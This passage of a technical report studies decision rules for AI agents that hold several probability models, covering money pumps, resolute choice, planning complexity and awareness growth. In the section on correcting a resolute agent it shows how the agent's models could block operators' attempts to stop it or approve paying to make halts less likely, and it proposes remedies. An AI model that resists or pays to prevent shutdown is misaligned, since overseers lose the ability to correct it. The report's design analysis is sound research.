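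Before the reading, following the indicator is worth 80 under both models, and guessing the opposite is worth 20. After the reading, the models disagree about which guess is better, an effect called dilation. The permissive step rule then lets the agent defy the indicator whichever way it points, which is worth 60 less under each model. If the agent has adopted the policy of following the indicator and treats it as the status quo, it keeps to the policy, because switching is always worse under one of the models. Dilation therefore doesn't undermine the proof, since models that disagree more are less likely to agree on abandoning the policy.

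An agent that asks its models for fresh approval after it learns something can be vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a trader charges 0.5 for the right to bet on White's painted coin after the toss. Before the toss, the bet is worth 1 under both models, so they approve the policy "pay the fee, then bet whichever side shows". After the toss, the models disagree about the bet, so an agent that treats its current holdings as the status quo refuses to bet and loses the 0.5 fee, whichever side is showing. The trader can repeat the offer with new coins, and both models will approve each purchase, for as long as the agent fails to foresee its own refusal.

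### Which reports should the agent plan for?

Hill argues that critics often demand consistency across the wrong set of contingencies. He imagines an investor in a drug company whose product has a one-third chance of performing normally, but she does not know how the remaining probability divides between good and bad performance. She prefers a bet on "good or bad" to one on "normal or bad", but prefers a bet on "normal" to one on "good". The company then announces only whether the performance is bad. If it is not, each pair becomes a choice between normal and good, so consistency seems to require her to choose the same one both times.

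This argument assumes that she expects exactly that announcement. If she thinks the company may also say nothing, she must also plan for silence. She may prefer "normal or bad" after hearing that the performance is not bad, and "good or bad" after hearing nothing. Her preference today then agrees with her preference in one of the cases she has planned for, so the argument does not show that she is inconsistent. Hill works this out for agents that judge each option by the model under which it does worst, and he says the main points hold for many other theories.

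He shows that his defence has a limit. If the investor knows that she will hear exactly "bad" or "not bad", consistency under the worst-case rule requires her set of models to be rectangular. This means that combining any model's probabilities for the possible reports with any models' conclusions from each report gives another model in the set. The investor's preferences about the drug cannot come from a set that is rectangular for this announcement.

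A rectangular set would also protect the agent from the trader with the painted coin. One model gives heads 0.2 if X shows, and the other gives heads 0.2 if not-X shows, so a rectangular set must also contain a model that gives heads 0.2 in both cases. Under that model the bet is worth −5.6 even before the toss, so the agent never pays the fee. This protection has a serious drawback, because the agent must treat as plausible a model in which a coin it knows is fair lands heads only a fifth of the time. Rectangularity also doesn't help with Elga's bets, where the agent learns nothing between the offers. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022) study the same property for a decision maker advised by a board of experts, and connect it with a way of combining their opinions that avoids sure regret.

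### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An agent whose plan may conflict with its later preferences can choose in three ways. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, assumes that it will follow through, and chooses afresh when the time comes. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks, in a phrase Siniscalchi takes from the economist Robert Strotz, "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". A resolute agent carries out its original plan even when it would choose differently if it started afresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice.

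Siniscalchi illustrates the conflict with an urn that contains 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. A green ball pays 1 whatever the agent does. The agent can take a safe option, which pays 0.5 if the ball is amber or blue, or wait to learn whether the ball is green and, if it isn't, bet on amber or on blue for a prize of 1.

This agent judges each option by its lowest value across the models. At the start, waiting and then betting on blue is worth 2/3 in every model. The safe option could be worth as little as 1/2, and waiting and then betting on amber as little as 1/3. But once the agent learns that the ball is not green, amber has at least a one-third chance and blue may have none, so the agent now prefers amber. The naive agent waits and switches to amber, the sophisticated one takes the safe option, and the resolute one waits and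 bets on blue.

The next table adds the two examples in which an agent that needs unanimous approval from its models treats its holdings as the status quo when it chooses again.

| Agent | Two bets (model 1, model 2) | Painted coin with fee (both models) | Urn (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12.5, −5 | −0.5 | 1/3 |
| Sophisticated | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Resolute | 5, 5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |

A sophisticated agent avoids the sure loss but also misses the gain. In the two-bet case, it gets the same result as an agent that follows the strict step rule and forecasts correctly.

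Economists often model sophisticated choice as a game between an agent's successive selves. Siniscalchi shows that an observer can detect sophisticated choice without this model, from how the agent ranks decision problems at the start. In the urn example, the sophisticated agent is indifferent between being able to choose amber or blue later and having only amber available. It would rather have only blue available, so it would pay to have amber removed. A developer could offer an AI agent the same trade to find out whether it expects to abandon its plan.

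Siniscalchi's method always yields an answer if preferences are complete and transitive, but when models disagree, it may not predict a single later choice. Under the permissive step rule, an agent that holds A may take B or refuse it. Siniscalchi breaks later ties using the agent's preference at the previous step. A designer could extend this treatment to incomparable options. After taking A, the agent would then take B because it had earlier approved both bets.

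Resolute choice is therefore less demanding for a unanimity agent than for a worst-case agent. In the urn example, the resolute worst-case agent has to bet on blue even though it ranks amber higher. With the two bets, the resolute unanimity agent only has to choose an option when its models disagree about which is better. As long as the conditions of the proof hold, it never chooses an option that is worse in every model. But it has to in cases like the supplier's, where paying is worse in every model once the goods have arrived.

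The ability to commit also affects what information is worth. A worst-case agent that sees the price indicator and then chooses afresh will act against it, because following it might never succeed and acting against it succeeds at least 11% of the time. Siniscalchi calculates that the indicator is worth 10 to this agent, compared with 70 if the agent can commit to following it. In other problems, a sophisticated agent may pay to avoid information. Hill replies that the decision to look should itself change the agent's set of models, and that on a proper analysis the agent refuses information only if it would displace other information the agent expected. Hill's reply suits an agent that can rebuild its set of models when it decides to look. Siniscalchi's account fits better if developers have fixed the set in advance.

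### Can developers still correct a resolute agent?

People find it hard to bind themselves to a plan, and Siniscalchi suggests a contract or delegation to a machine. A developer can have the agent store the chosen policy and execute it. Storing an instruction for every possible history would often be impractical, but Bewley finds in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* that an agent may not need detailed contingent plans to reach an undominated program.

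A harder problem arises when the developers change their minds. If stopping counts as a change of policy, any model that favours the policy can block the stop. In the example with the untrustworthy seller, a warning backed by two of the three models had no effect. Letting the operators' instructions override the vote would solve this, but interrupting a policy can leave the agent worse off than if it had never started.

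*Time-Consistently Undominated Policies* (Brendon and Ellison, 2017) discusses a similar problem for governments. The usual approach in economics is to commit to the policy that looks best from the first period. Such a policy may depend on promises that the government would later rather break, much as the agent would rather not pay the supplier. In some models of social insurance, the policy eventually drives almost everyone's consumption toward zero, because the early gains in incentives outweigh the later misery.

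They also ask what a government should do if it learns in period 60 that the economy doesn't work as it had assumed. Starting again breaks the commitment, and keeping to the old plan is "surely undesirable". Working out what it would have chosen at the start if it had known is artificial and may no longer be possible. They propose choosing a policy that stays undominated in every period, so that the government can choose again by the same standard when it learns something new. Their test for ruling out a policy compares judgements made in different periods rather than under different models, but an AI developer could also use a standard that does not depend on the starting date.

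Another approach is to include the chance of a halt in the original vote. Let s be the probability that operators stop the agent between the two bets. If the agent takes A first, the policy of taking both bets is worth 5 + 7.5s under model 1 and 5 − 10s under model 2, so it beats refusing everything under both models if s is below 0.5. If the agent takes B first, s has to be below 0.4, so the policy can tolerate a higher risk of interruption when A comes first.

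But if the models take halts into account when they vote, they may also favour preventing them. With the two bets, the models would not agree to spend anything on preventing a halt, because a halt after A is a gain under model 1. With the painted coin, a halt between the fee and the toss means a loss of 1 under both models, so both would approve a small payment to make it less likely. The developers could forbid such payments, or require every model to rank the agent's position above the starting point at each stage where the agent might be halted. This requirement rules out taking either of Elga's bets first, since each bet alone ranks below the starting point under one of the models. The agent would therefore refuse both bets, as it does under the strict step rule.

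## How hard is each kind of agreement to compute?

An agent can carry out an agreed policy only if it can find one. Checking whether the models agree on a single action takes little computation, but the number of policies grows so fast that an agent can rarely compare them one by one.

Suppose an agent has two models. At each step it chooses between the status quo and one alternative, and then sees one of two possible observations. Under the strict step rule, if it looks only at the next action, it calculates one expected value for each model and action, or four per step.

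A policy must specify an action after every sequence of observations. There is one decision point at the first step, two at the second, then four, eight and sixteen, which makes 31 over five steps. With two actions at each point, there are 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. (This count leaves out instructions for histories that the policy itself rules out.)

| Steps | Calculations for all step checks | Decision points in a policy | Policies |
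|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 20 | 31 | 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 40 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

A computer that evaluates a million policies per second would need about 36 minutes per model to check every policy for five steps, and it would never finish for ten.

A step rule with accurate forecasts falls in between. The agent must work out its own later votes, which may depend on what it did earlier, so it must consider every history of actions and observations. Over five steps there are 341 histories, which require 1,364 calculations for two actions and two models. The total is this low because the strict step rule settles on one action at each history, so the agent carries only one number per model back to the previous step.

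### Working backward with sets of policies

An agent with a single model can use backward induction to find its best policy without listing them all. At each of the last choices, it keeps the best action and replaces the choice with that action's expected value. It then repeats this one step earlier until it reaches the start. This method does not carry over directly to an agent whose models disagree, because no single number can represent the value of a choice between incomparable options.

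In *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) instead pass a set of policies back through the decision tree. At a choice, the agent pools the remaining policies from each action. At a chance event, it combines every remaining policy on one branch with every remaining policy on the others. After each step, it removes any policy that another one beats in every model, given what the agent would know at that point.

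In one of their examples, a walker decides whether to take a waterproof. With it, the day is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, the day is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The walker can first buy a newspaper for its weather forecast, at a price c. The best available estimate is that the forecast will be for rain with probability 0.6, and that the probability of rain is 0.7 after a wet forecast and 0.2 after a dry one. The walker does not fully trust this estimate, so each model is a mixture with 90% of the weight on the estimate and 10% on an arbitrary distribution.

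There are six policies, two without the newspaper and four with it. The walker reasons backward:

- Without the newspaper, the models disagree about the waterproof, so both policies survive.
- After a forecast of rain, every model ranks taking the waterproof higher, by at least 0.91. After a dry forecast, every model ranks leaving it higher, by at least 1.26.
- Of the four policies that include the newspaper, only "follow the forecast" is therefore left.
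- At the first choice, following the forecast beats either policy without the newspaper by between 0.58 and 1.58, before subtracting the price.

The walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58. Above 1.58, the walker should not buy it, and may either take the waterproof or leave it. Between those prices, all three remaining policies are undominated. A walker who fully trusted the estimate would have a single cut-off price of 1.2.

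This walker never had to compare more than three policies at once. In a larger example, about whether to test a site before drilling for oil, Huntley and Troffaes also compare at most three policies at a time, instead of ten. The only policy that survives is to drill without testing.

They prove that this method always finds exactly the undominated policies, as long as every model gives every event a positive probability. It also works for E-admissibility. The proof depends on a rejected continuation never becoming acceptable as part of a larger policy. This holds for unanimity because a switch partway through that is better in every model also improves the whole policy in every model. Unanimity is not subtree perfect, but the method still works because it can remove a surviving policy when it reaches an earlier point in the tree.

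The strict policy rule can use the same method if the agent compares policies with the status quo only at the start. If the agent also removed every continuation that didn't beat its current holdings, it would discard bet B after accepting bet A, which would rule out the policy of taking both of Elga's bets.

Backward induction fails for interval dominance, a rule that rejects an option only if its highest value across the models is below another option's lowest. Suppose a proposition G has probability 1/4 under one model and 3/4 under the other. A fair coin decides what the agent faces:

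- On heads, it chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a bet that pays 3.5 if G is true and 1.5 if G is false.
- On tails, it receives a ticket that pays 4 if G is true and nothing otherwise.

After heads, the bet is worth between 2 and 3, so the rule rejects the payment. But before the toss, the policy of taking the payment is worth between 1 and 2, and the policy of taking the bet is worth between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the rule would have kept both policies if it had been applied to whole policies.

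The rule is still useful as a first filter because it needs only two numbers per option. Huntley and Troffaes show that an agent can use it throughout the backward pass, then compare the remaining policies model by model, and end up with exactly the set of undominated policies.

The worst-case rule, called Γ-maximin, fails more seriously, because backward induction can end with a policy that the rule ranks below one already discarded. With Siniscalchi's urn, for example, backward induction discards the policy of waiting and betting on blue, worth 2/3, and ends with the safe option, whose worst case is 1/2.

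### When too many policies survive

Backward induction saves little work if the models disagree on most choices. Suppose the agent gets one of twenty tasks at random, each equally likely under both models. Each task has two options. One has a positive value under model 1 and is worth 0 under model 2, and the other has these values reversed. The positive value is 1 in the first task and doubles with each task after that. Neither option is dominated in any task, so the agent keeps both. Combining the tasks gives 2²⁰ policies, or just over a million. None of these is dominated, because any change that raises a policy's value under one model lowers it by the same amount under the other.

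Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that if the models differ widely, the set of surviving policies eventually becomes too large to handle, and the agent may have to approximate. The agent could save space by storing only one policy for each distinct pair of values. If all twenty tasks had equal stakes, this would reduce the million policies to 21, but because the stakes double from one task to the next, every policy has a different pair.

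But the agent may not need the whole set. Under the permissive policy rule, it can choose weights for its models and find the best policy under their weighted average. If the decision tree is written out in full, this takes little more work than planning with one model.

The strict policy rule is more demanding, because a policy that is best for some weights may still be worse than the status quo in one model. With Elga's bets, if model 1 has a weight above 4/7, the best policy is to accept only A, which is worse than the status quo in model 2. If the agent may choose by lottery, it can find a suitable policy with linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The time this takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size (polynomial time).

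Without lotteries, the search can be hard even with two models. Suppose the stakes in the tasks are arbitrary whole numbers, and each model values the status quo at just under half the average stake. A fixed policy beats the status quo under both models only if the stakes can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they can is a classic problem with no known method that is fast in every case. A lottery makes the search trivial, because tossing a coin in each task is worth half the average stake under both models.

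An agent can also save work by planning less. In the second part of his theory, Bewley develops an analogue of dynamic programming, called maxmin programming, and shows that in certain circumstances an agent can achieve a maximal program by making a finite calculation in each period. The calculation ignores states in the distant future and could also ignore unlikely contingencies. Such an agent would behave much like a satisficer, who looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. This result is encouraging for the permissive policy rule, which requires only maximality, but it helps less with the strict policy rule, because a maximal program need not beat the status quo in every model.

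### Finding one policy that works in every model

Planning problems are often too large to write out as trees, so researchers describe them more compactly as Markov decision processes, in which the world is in one of a fixed set of states. The chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An agent with one model can therefore plan an action for each state and time step without considering how the world reached that state.

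In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2018) study an agent that has several sets of transition probabilities and does not know which one is true. Their example is a treatment that must work for two populations when doctors cannot tell which population a patient belongs to. Each set is a model in this report's sense, and the true model does not change from start to finish.

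The strict step rule still takes little computation in this setting, even with accurate forecasts. If the state includes the status quo and no observation ever rules out a model, the models' votes depend only on the state and the step, so the agent needs one calculation for each combination of model, state, action and step. Finding a good policy is harder because past observations are evidence about which model is true, so the best action may depend on the whole history.

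The added difficulty depends on what the policy has to achieve. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), Bovy, Probine and colleagues ask whether one policy can reach a target expected reward over a fixed number of steps in every model. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues study this problem for agents that see only part of the state. Raskin and Sankur ask whether one policy can reach a target state under each of two models, and in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges allow any number of models. In *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2019), Steimle instead maximises a weighted average of the models' values.

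Three complexity classes describe how hard these problems are. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class ∃R lies between them, and its standard problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. All known methods for solving hard problems take exponential time in the worst case.

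| Goal | Assumptions | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target expected reward in every model | Visible state, policy may use the whole history | PSPACE-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
| Same | Partly visible state, policy may use the whole history | PSPACE-complete | Brice and colleagues |
| Same | Visible state, policy uses only the current state and step | ∃R-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
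| Same | No informative observations, or no randomness in transitions and observations | NP-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
| Reach a target state with probability 1 in every model | Two models | Polynomial time | Raskin and Sankur |
| Same | Any number of models | PSPACE-complete | van der Vegt and colleagues |
| Reach a target state with a required probability in every model | Two models | NP-hard | Raskin and Sankur |
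| Maximise a weighted average over models | Policy may adapt to what the agent learns about the models | PSPACE-hard | Steimle |
| Same | Policy may not adapt | NP-hard | Steimle |

The first row is closest to the strict policy rule. If we subtract the status quo's expected reward under each model from that model's rewards, a policy has a positive value in every model exactly when it beats the status quo in every model. With one model and a visible state, an agent can find the best policy in polynomial time. With several models, the problem is as hard as planning with one model in a partly visible world, because the agent can see the state but not which model is true.

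Ignoring its history makes the agent's problem only slightly easier. With one model, the agent loses nothing by doing so, because the best policy depends only on the current state and the step. With several models, the best policy usually has to randomise, and an agent without memory must make each random choice independently. Bovy and colleagues show that this independence makes the problem ∃R-complete. They also show that an agent with full memory can achieve the best worst-case result by randomising over no more deterministic policies than there are models.

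Reaching a target with certainty is easier because the agent only has to track which models its observations have ruled out, and a model stays ruled out. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this to solve the problem with an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory, whereas the corresponding problem for partly visible worlds in general requires exponential time in the worst case. The policy itself may still need memory that grows exponentially with the number of models.

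However, Raskin and Sankur show that when the required probabilities are below 1, the problem is NP-hard for two models, even if the agent can never return to a state it has left. It stays NP-hard if the answer only has to be right when the policy either meets the required probabilities or misses one of them by more than a set margin.

Their results also include an easy case. Suppose the agent can repeat an action any number of times without getting stuck, and a certain result follows with probability 0.2 under one model and 0.8 under the other. By their formula, 26 trials are enough to identify the true model with at most a 1% chance of error. The agent can then follow the best policy for that model, losing at most 1% of its best possible chance of success under either model. The hard cases are those where the agent must commit before it has learned enough.

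Choosing weights for the models makes the computation easier only in some cases. Averaging takes little computation in a tree that is written out in full, but in the compact description the weights shift as evidence comes in, so the agent has to track them as well as the state. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, show how hard this is by translating known hard problems in logic into planning problems with several models. They also apply weighted averaging to medical decisions, where competing data sources can lead to different recommended policies.

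These bounds describe the worst case, and practical problems may be easier. Brice and colleagues report an algorithm that significantly outperforms the only earlier one on classical benchmarks. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) develop new exact methods, noting that computational complexity had limited earlier ones to small instances. The more successful method in Steimle's dissertation is a customised form of branch and bound, which discards groups of policies that provably cannot beat the best one found so far.

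### Letting a different model apply at each step

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the same model to apply throughout. Planners often drop this requirement and allow a different model to apply at each step, independently of the others. This is a broader form of the rectangularity that Hill discusses, which concerned only what the agent learns. It makes worst-case planning cheap, because the agent can work backward with one number per state:

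V_t(s) = max over actions a of min over models m of [r(s, a) + Σ P_m(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)].

Here V_t(s) is the value of being in state s at step t, r is the immediate reward, and P_m is model m's probability of moving to state s′. The worst model for one step no longer depends on the worst model for another, so the agent never has to consider a whole policy at once.

In this broader form, rectangularity does affect Elga's bets, because the planner values each bet as a separate step. It values bet A at −5 using model 2 and bet B at −7.5 using model 1. The worst case for taking both is therefore −5 − 7.5 = −12.5, and the planner refuses both bets.

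No single model supports this figure, because H would need a probability of 0.8 for the first bet and 0.1 for the second. Rectangularity drops the requirement that the same model apply to both bets, which is what lets each bet cover the other's losses. The planner does more work than an agent that follows the strict step rule and gets the same result.

Rectangularity still allows some sacrifices. If the agent loses 1 now and the expected gain from the next step is at least 3 under every model, the worst case is still a net gain of 2. But the assumption removes the benefit of hedging, where a gain under one model makes up for a loss under another.

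A designer can still use a rectangular planner as a quick test. The combinations it considers include the original models, so a policy that beats the status quo under every combination also beats it under every original model. A policy that fails the test may still beat the status quo under every original model, as the two bets show. The test is most informative when the uncertainty at one step is unrelated to the uncertainty at the next, for example when the agent deals with a series of unconnected traders.

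Raskin and Sankur criticise the assumption because it gives only pessimistic guarantees and ignores what the agent could learn from its history. Steimle tested it in case studies on machine maintenance and preventing cardiovascular disease, and found that it can lead to overly aggressive actions. The resulting policy can do worse in every model than one that uses the average value of each parameter. Such a policy is dominated, so neither policy rule would allow it.

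## What does agreement on a policy cost when future offers are unknown?

All these planning methods need a list of possible future events and their probabilities. An agent that deals with strangers seldom has one. In Elga's example, the agent knows that bet B will follow bet A. Without that knowledge, its models would not agree on taking A.

### When the second bet may not come

Suppose the seller offers B only after the agent has taken A, and then only with probability q. Under model 1, adding B lowers the value of the agent's holdings from 12.5 to 5, so the policy "take A, then B if offered" is worth 12.5 − 7.5q. Under model 2, adding B raises the value from −5 to 5, so the policy is worth −5 + 10q. The policy has positive value under model 1 for any q, but under model 2 only if q is above 0.5, so requiring agreement rules it out at lower values of q. A missing offer does the same damage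 as a halt by the operators between the two bets, because either one leaves the agent holding A without B to hedge it.

The models may also assign different values to q. If q is 0.2 in model 1 and 0.7 in model 2, the policy is worth 11 under the first and 2 under the second, so both approve it. But an agent that sees no connection between H and the seller's reliability should pair each probability of H with each value of q, which gives it four models. The lowest value of q then determines whether the policy is approved. With a probability of 0.8 for H and a q of 0.2, the policy has an expected loss of 3, so that model blocks it even if the expected value is positive under all the others.

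A right to withdraw makes the agent much less dependent on the forecast. Suppose it can cancel A for a fee of 1 if B does not arrive. It then gains 5 with probability q and loses 1 otherwise, so the expected value is 6q − 1 under both models. The threshold for q falls from 1/2 to 1/6. With q at 0.4, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse A | 0 | 0 |
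| Take A, then B if offered | 9.5 | −1 |
| Take A, then B if offered, otherwise cancel A | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a fee of c, q must exceed c/(5 + c). At a fee of 5, the threshold is back at 1/2, because the fee for cancelling A then equals the expected loss from keeping it under model 2.

The right to cancel is useful only if the agent will exercise it. If B fails to arrive, A is worth 12.5 under model 1 and cancelling is worth −1, so an agent that treats its holdings as the status quo will keep A. To cancel, the agent has to treat the policy in force as the status quo. The policy also needs a deadline, because an offer that has not arrived might still come.

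The threshold of 1/2 depends on the seller offering B only to holders of A. Suppose instead that B is offered with probability q whether or not the agent took A. An agent that can choose by lottery can then take A with probability q and accept B whenever it is offered. It then holds each bet with probability q, so the policy is worth 5q under both models, which is positive however small q is. Any probability of taking A between 0.6q and 2q also works, so an agent unsure of q can find a suitable lottery as long as its highest estimate of q is less than about three times its lowest.

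### When any sequence of offers is possible

Suppose the agent has no forecast of future offers. Any finite sequence may come, and the offers may stop at any point. The agent wants a policy that cannot leave it worse off than when it started, under any model and in any sequence. The condition for this is derived here rather than taken from a source, and its proof is short.

Let x₀ be what the agent holds at the start, and let xₙ be what it holds after the nth offer if it follows the policy. The final holdings are no worse than x₀ in every model and every sequence exactly when

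E_m[u(xₙ)] ≥ E_m[u(x₀)] for every model m, after every offer in every sequence.

If the condition holds after every offer, it holds after the last one, so the final holdings satisfy it. Conversely, suppose some model ranks the holdings after the nth offer below x₀. The offers might have stopped there. The agent could not have known whether more were coming, so it would have held the same things and finished with holdings that the model ranks below x₀. The condition requires "no worse" instead of "better" because some sequences contain nothing worth accepting.

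Requiring the models to agree on the whole policy thus becomes a check at each offer. An agent that starts with nothing must refuse both of Elga's bets, because each bet alone has a negative value under one of the models. It would also refuse both under the strict step rule.

Once the agent has gained something, the two checks can give different results, because the strict step rule compares each new position with the current one, while the accumulated-holdings check compares it with the starting position. Suppose the first offer is a gift of 6, followed by A and then B. Each pair in the table shows the values under model 1 and model 2.

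| After the offer of | Accumulated holdings no worse than the start | Strict step rule |
|---|---|---|
| A gift of 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Bet A | 18.5, 1 | 6, 6 |
| Bet B | 11, 11 | 6, 6 |

The agent in the middle column can take A because its earlier gain covers the loss of 5 under model 2. In effect, each model has a budget equal to the agent's gains under that model so far, and a bet is acceptable if it leaves no budget below zero. The strict step rule always passes this check because it never lets any model's value fall, but it leaves the budgets unused.

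If the agent spends its budget on A and B never arrives, it has gone from a sure 6 to a position worth only 1 under model 2. A trader can also exploit the budget by giving the agent A and then charging 1 to take it back. The models disagree about each step, so an agent that may accept any permitted offer could go from 6 to 5, and then from 5 to 4. It must refuse a third round, because taking A again would bring model 2's value to −1. The agent could lose the rest of the gift through other bets, but it could never fall below its starting point. The memory rule from the debate on money pumps would stop this. The agent gave up a sure 6 when it took A, so it may not swap A for a sure 5, but it may still add B and reach 11.

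### When offers carry information

The proof assumes that offers carry no information about H, so each model's probability for H stays the same whatever the seller offers. A seller who knows whether H is true can break the guarantee by offering A only when it is. After taking A, the agent with the gift of 6 values its position at 18.5 under one model and 1 under the other, but A will certainly lose 10, leaving the agent at −4. The seller will not then offer B, because the agent would win that bet.

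The agent can protect itself by treating the offer as evidence. Let r be the probability that the seller is informed, and suppose an uninformed seller would offer A regardless. Under model 2, the offer raises the probability of H from 0.8 to 0.8/(1 − 0.2r). The gift covers the expected loss on A only if this probability is at most 0.84, so r can be at most 5/21, or about 24%. An agent that suspects one seller in four is informed should therefore keep its 6 and refuse the offer.

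Updating on the current offer does not restore the full guarantee, because a later offer may also be informative. Suppose the agent takes A from an honest seller, and the next offer reveals that H is true. The agent's holdings are now worth −4 under every model, even though it has taken no further action. If an offer could reveal whether H is true, a policy is safe in every sequence only if its holdings never fall below their starting value, whether H is true or false. The agent would then need a cushion of 10 before taking A, instead of 5.

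The strict step rule does not meet this standard either, because a bet that every model favours can still lose. It gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the evidence that each model expects. The accumulated-holdings check cannot give even this average guarantee without a forecast of the offers.

### Possibilities the agent has not conceived of

Even the agent with no forecast could describe every offer it might receive. Awareness growth is a different problem, in which the agent meets possibilities it had given no probability because it had not thought of them. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, gives the example of new diseases such as COVID-19, where familiar actions had unfamiliar consequences.

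According to Vierø, a decision maker in this position cannot design a contingent plan that is sure to remain optimal. She can plan consistently for what she can describe, and she can expect to make discoveries without knowing what they will be. After a discovery, she may change course and still maintain that her original plan was right given what she knew. A vote on a whole policy therefore settles only what to do in the contingencies that the models can describe.

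One worry is that unforeseen options will gradually make the agent's preferences complete. Petersen argues against this on the grounds that the agent freely picked among permissible plans at the start, but that argument does not cover options that no plan included. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore treats awareness growth, in which the agent learns of new options, as a separate case. The result depends on whether the agent discovers new outcomes or only new routes to old ones.

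In the first case, the unexpected offer includes only old outcomes. The agent chooses between the earlier tickets A (worth 6 and 2) and B (worth 2 and 6). It takes B and believes that it has finished, but then discovers that it can still swap B for A. The same two tickets are available as before. Petersen proves that if the tree has no chance events and the available outcomes stay fixed, the agent remains as free to choose as it was. If no alternative dominated an outcome on the original menu, none can dominate it on a menu that adds nothing.

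Suppose instead that the agent is unexpectedly offered A-minus in exchange for B. Petersen's Global-DSM rule extends Dynamic Strong Maximality to changes in what the agent is aware of. Under this rule, the agent must not pick anything worse than an option it knew it had. It knowingly gave up A, which is better than A-minus, so it must keep B, as it must under the memory rule, even though its models still disagree about whether B is better than A-minus.

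Global-DSM ignores whatever lay beyond the branches that the agent did not take. If an agent refuses bet A without knowing about bet B, and is then offered B, it may refuse B as well because it never knew that it could have had both. Petersen excuses some missed gains because ignorance would have hurt an agent with complete preferences too. That is fair if the agent takes ticket A and later learns that ticket B came with a bonus of 10. It is less convincing for Elga's bets, where incompleteness does make ignorance more harmful, since an agent with a single probability for H always takes at least one bet, even without foresight.

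Petersen also gives a limit on how far this kind of completion can go. He divides outcomes into comparability classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes. At least as many outcomes remain open to free choice as there are classes, no matter how the agent's awareness grows. In the ticket example, A and A-minus form one class and B and B-minus form the other, so the agent never has to rank A against B, the best tickets in the two classes.

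This bound requires comparability to be transitive, which it is not for a unanimity agent that can hold cash. A sure payment of 7 beats both A and B in every model, so it is comparable with each of them, but A and B are not comparable with each other. Outcomes therefore can't be divided into classes as the bound requires. The agent can still choose freely between incomparable outcomes as long as no outcome beats either of them, by a weaker result of Petersen's. But if the agent has knowingly passed up A with a bonus of 1, for example, Global-DSM forbids A, so it must take B. An agent that has passed up many good options may have few free choices left.

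### Should the agent reconsider its commitment?

Awareness growth is a more serious problem for a resolute agent, because its policy may contain no instruction for the new situation, or a disastrous one. AI researchers call an agent "updateless" if it keeps judging its policies from the standpoint it had at the start. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) distinguishes two kinds. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and carries on. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities it should have assigned at the start, had it known of the new possibility, and then follows the policy that is best under those probabilities, choosing only among policies that match what it has already done.

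Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent writes a new prior over a larger set of possibilities and compares policies without conditioning that prior on its observations.

Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her whole policy. If he swerves and she dares, she gets 0. If he dares, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring too, because they crash. Always daring looks best, because an opponent who foresees it will swerve. Then Alice sees him dare, which her model had ruled out, and she realizes that some opponents are crazy and dare whatever she does. If her revised prior for a crazy opponent is p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when he dares is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above one in ten.

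A normal opponent can exploit this. He foresees that if he dares, Alice will think of the crazy type and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They describe a compromise in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but an Alice who does this crashes whenever her opponent really is crazy. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable, and I think they are right, at least where a crash is much worse than a concession.

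An agent with several models can revise every one of its priors and still act as a closed-minded agent would. Suppose Alice revises her two models' priors for a crazy opponent to 0.05 and 0.3. Always daring is then worth −0.5 under the first model and −3 under the second, while swerving is worth −1. Daring is better under one model and swerving under the other, so if the old policy is her status quo, she dares. If a designer is worried about crashes, it would be safer to make swerving the default after an event that every model had ruled out.

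The example assumes that the agent can find a sensible revised prior. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities and shifts some probability to the new one. It doesn't specify how much to shift, so each of the agent's models can become a range of models. Macé and colleagues also report that several philosophers object that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. If H concerns the economy, for instance, realising that the seller might go bankrupt could reasonably change the odds on H.

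Macé and colleagues worry that AI systems will commit too early. In a contest of threats, whoever commits first gains an advantage, so each side has a reason to commit before thinking carefully. Even an open-minded agent might want to stop being open to reconsidering if doing so takes too many resources, if it expects to acquire beliefs that it now rejects, or if others respond better to a policy that they can easily simulate. In a contest of threats, the last reason favors the early commitment that the proposal was meant to make less dangerous.

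### Decision trees that grow

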